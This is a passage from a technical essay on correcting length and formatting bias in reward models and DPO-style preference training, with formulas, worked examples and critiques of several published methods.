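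The same procedure works for any feature that software can count. Huang and colleagues report that it also reduces bias towards Markdown features and can correct GPT-4's choices as a judge. When they trained language models on corrected rewards, the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate improved in all four combinations of language model and reward model they tried.

That last result is not fully independent evidence that the correction works. The correction assumes that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones, and the length-controlled win rate also removes the effect of length. If longer answers are better on some prompts, both the training method and the measure can wrongly discount that benefit, so the win rate can rise even if the answers haven't improved.

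### Pairs that separate content from length

Kim and colleagues create pairs of answers that differ in either length or content, but not both. They started with 50,000 pairs whose preferred answer was clearly longer and used GPT-4o-mini to produce about 945,000 variations. Some variations keep the meaning but add or remove filler, repetition or formatting. Others stay about the same length but lose detail or change a fact. A classifier then checked whether the edits had kept or changed the meaning as intended.

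The procedure for finding and correcting biased pairs runs as follows:

1. A reference reward model scores the original answers and prefers A, the longer one, to B.
2. The reward model scores several variations in which A or B has the same content but a different length.
3. If its preference reverses in more than half of these comparisons, the pair counts as biased.
4. A shortened copy of A, about as long as B, goes into the training data with B as the preferred answer.
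5. The original A also goes in as the preferred answer against a version of similar length with worse content.

By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased. The final training set had about 412,000 comparisons.

The language model trained with the corrected reward model wrote answers that were 45% shorter than those of the model trained with the uncorrected one. Its length-controlled win rate against Llama 2 7B Chat rose from 19% to 37%. Its ordinary win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%, which is more convincing because that score gives no credit for brevity and an automated judge may even favour longer answers. The shorter answers must therefore have won for some other reason. This is probably the strongest of the 2026 results on length bias, although the models were small and the model they were compared with dated from 2023.

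The reward model itself did less well, with an accuracy of 50.6% on the first version of RewardBench, compared with 48.6% for the uncorrected model. Both are close to chance, so the claim that the correction preserves general performance means little here. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. This shows that the bias towards length had gone, but because 49% is also close to chance, it doesn't show that the reward model had learned to recognise the better answer.

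Another weakness is that no person checked the labels. Step 4 treats B as the better answer because a reward model preferred it once A was shorter. If shortening A removed a useful example that the classifier overlooked, the training data will teach the reward model to undervalue such examples.

### Length terms in DPO

Researchers can also subtract a length penalty from the reward during training:

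r_penalised(x, y) = r(x, y) − α × |y|

where α is the penalty per token or character. DPO has no separate reward to subtract from, but combining this penalty with the formula for ideal training gives a version of DPO with the same effect:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid( β log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) − β log(π(b)/π_ref(b)) + α(|a| − |b|) )

Here π(a) is the probability that the model being trained gives answer a, and π_ref(a) is the reference copy's probability. Without the final term, this is ordinary DPO. R-DPO, a 2024 method, adds a length term of this kind.

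Suppose the judge preferred a, a is 200 tokens longer than b, and α is 0.005. The length term is then +1, which by itself predicts a 73% chance that the judge would choose a. Because length explains much of the choice, training makes a smaller change to the model. If a is instead 200 tokens shorter than b, the term is −1 and training makes a larger change in favour of a.

SimPO, another DPO-style method from 2024, scores an answer by its average log-probability per token instead of its total log-probability, which depends on the answer's length.

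These adjustments may not be enough when training runs for several rounds. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) found that adding a length penalty or R-DPO to iterative DPO made answers only somewhat shorter. The paper's own method, which tries to stop preferences from drifting between rounds, reduced length more. This fits the finding in *From Lists to Emojis* that repeated rounds amplify a format bias. A penalty can also have side effects, such as the overconfidence that Lamparth and colleagues observed.

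*Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Findings of the ACL, 2026) presents POET, a method that trims both answers in a pair to the length of the shorter one before training. This removes the length difference from every pair, along with the end of the longer answer, where recaps and closing offers usually appear. POET improved on standard DPO and SimPO by up to 11.8 points on AlpacaEval 2, but a better win rate doesn't by itself show that the answers became shorter.

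### Restoring length when the question needs it

All these corrections apply the same rule to every prompt. Bu and colleagues argue that the right length depends on the question. People tend to want more from "Explain to me like I'm five" than from "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" Their method, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads but adds a third that reads only the prompt:

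r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length_score(x, y)

The third head produces w(x), the weight that length should have for that prompt. ALBM removes length from the main score, then adds back as much of it as the prompt seems to require.

Suppose a short answer scores 2.0 for quality and 0.2 for length, a long answer scores 1.8 and 1.0, and the total score is quality plus w times length. For a question about a command-line flag, w might be 0.1, and the short answer scores higher, 2.02 to 1.90. For a request to explain how vaccines work, w might be 0.8, and the long answer scores higher, 2.60 to 2.16. The totals are equal when w is 0.25.

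The table compares ALBM with three other reward models on WebGPT. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by the relative lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, so "length-sensitive" pairs are presumably those where people preferred the longer answer.

| Reward model | Correlation with length | Accuracy, % | Errors on length-sensitive pairs, % | Errors on other pairs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
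| Ordinary | 0.51 | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Balanced training data | −0.11 | 59.1 | 44.3 | 37.2 |
| ODIN | −0.07 | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| ALBM | −0.02 | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

The ordinary model judges most pairs correctly when the longer answer is better, but gets most of the rest wrong. ODIN and data balancing both make the two error rates similar but reduce overall accuracy. ALBM is the only correction that is more accurate than the ordinary model, though only by one percentage point.

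A language model trained with ALBM averaged 228 tokens per answer, compared with 261 for one trained with the ordinary reward model. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM-trained model's answers in 37% of comparisons and the other model's in 28%. It preferred the ALBM-trained model's answers more often on both kinds of question.

Sorting pairs by which answer won doesn't show that ALBM can infer from a question how long the answer should be, but another of the team's tests comes closer. They took questions from online forums about academia, cooking, baking and the law. For each pair of answers, they lengthened the preferred one and shortened the rejected one, then did the reverse. The more the reward model's accuracy changed, the more it was relying on length. ALBM's reliance on length varied between forums in roughly the same way as the link between length and human ratings. ODIN relied little on length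 in any of the forums.

### A reward with the surface as an input

Of these methods, ALBM comes closest to suiting a model that works across several interfaces. A system prompt is part of x, so w(x) could in principle be high for a chat window and negative for a phone call. But ALBM's training data contain no phone calls. Its only adjustable feature is length, so it couldn't learn to reject a code fence while accepting a long program.

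A more general reward would include the rendering surface, s, and a separate weight for each feature:

r(x, y, s) = quality(x, y) + Σ_k w_k(x, s) × f_k(y)

Each f_k measures one feature, such as length, lists or a preamble, and w_k is the weight that feature should have for this prompt on this surface. Suppose people choose a bulleted answer over the same content in prose 70% of the time on a screen, but 30% of the time when they hear it. A reward model trained without s on equal numbers of both comparisons would learn to be neutral, because the average preference is 50%. A test that averaged over both surfaces would find no format bias, even though the reward was wrong on each.

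A reward that adds up feature scores works less well when the output goes to a parser, because a greeting makes the whole answer unusable. In that case, the reward should first check whether the output parses and give no credit if it doesn't. Software can run this check without human judges.

Comparing how people rate answers on a screen and through a loudspeaker requires them to judge the same answers both ways. Cho and colleagues collected preferences for spoken answers, but there are no matching judgments of those answers read on a screen.

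Cai et al. (2026), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, offer a possible shortcut. In ordinary training, two answers compete for one prompt. They also train on comparisons in which two prompts compete for one answer:

P(x₁ fits y better than x₂) = sigmoid( r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y) )

A 150-word answer should score higher when the prompt asks for at most 200 words than when it sets no limit, and lower when the prompt asks for at most 100. Software can write these prompts by counting the words in existing answers. Cai et al. report that training on these comparisons reduces length bias and helps models follow length instructions, both with a reward model and with DPO.

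The same approach might work for surfaces. Take two answers, the bare code `s.split()` and a chat-style reply, and two prompts that differ in one line about how the reply will be used. In the first prompt, a program will save the reply as a Python file. In the second, a beginner will read it in a chat window. The bare code should score higher with the first prompt, and the chat-style reply with the second. This wouldn't require writing new answers, but someone would have to decide which prompt suits each one.

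Developers might need only a modest number of examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, about 500 biased pairs were enough to give a reward model a strong preference for bold text. But a rule that depends on the surface is harder to learn than a general liking for bold, and the reward model might respond to the word "loudspeaker" rather than the situation. Developers would need to describe each surface in many ways, including system prompts that describe a telephone service without mentioning speech. They would also have to give the language model the same information when it answers real requests.

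No published reward model appears to take the rendering surface as an input. ALBM adapts to the question, and Cai et al. use explicit length instructions. Arena's decision about search scores shows only that the effects of style vary. Companies that build voice and coding products may have private methods that do more.

### When correction goes too far

A perfectly neutral reward wouldn't remove a habit the model already has. Under the formula for ideal training, two versions of an answer that get the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference copy. A model that learned from demonstrations to use bullets in six answers out of ten would still do so after training with a reward that ignored bullets. The correction only keeps preference training from strengthening the habit.

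A reward that is neutral between lists and prose also doesn't teach the model when to use each. Eight installation steps are easier to follow when numbered, but a message of condolence reads badly as bullets. To learn the difference, the model needs comparisons in which the list wins for the installation steps and loses for the condolence message.

Fein and colleagues want length to make no difference to the reward when answers are equally correct, so that padding alone can't lift a wrong answer above a right one. This aim is narrower than ignoring length everywhere, because a longer answer can still win if it contains something useful. However, "correct" is much easier to define for school mathematics than for career advice.

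A stronger correction can make a model worse. In experiments by Bu and colleagues, training with balanced data produced answers averaging 125 tokens, compared with 198 before any reinforcement learning. On length-sensitive questions, these answers won 20% of comparisons with the ordinary model's and lost 56%. A developer who measured only length would have picked this model as the best of the five tested.
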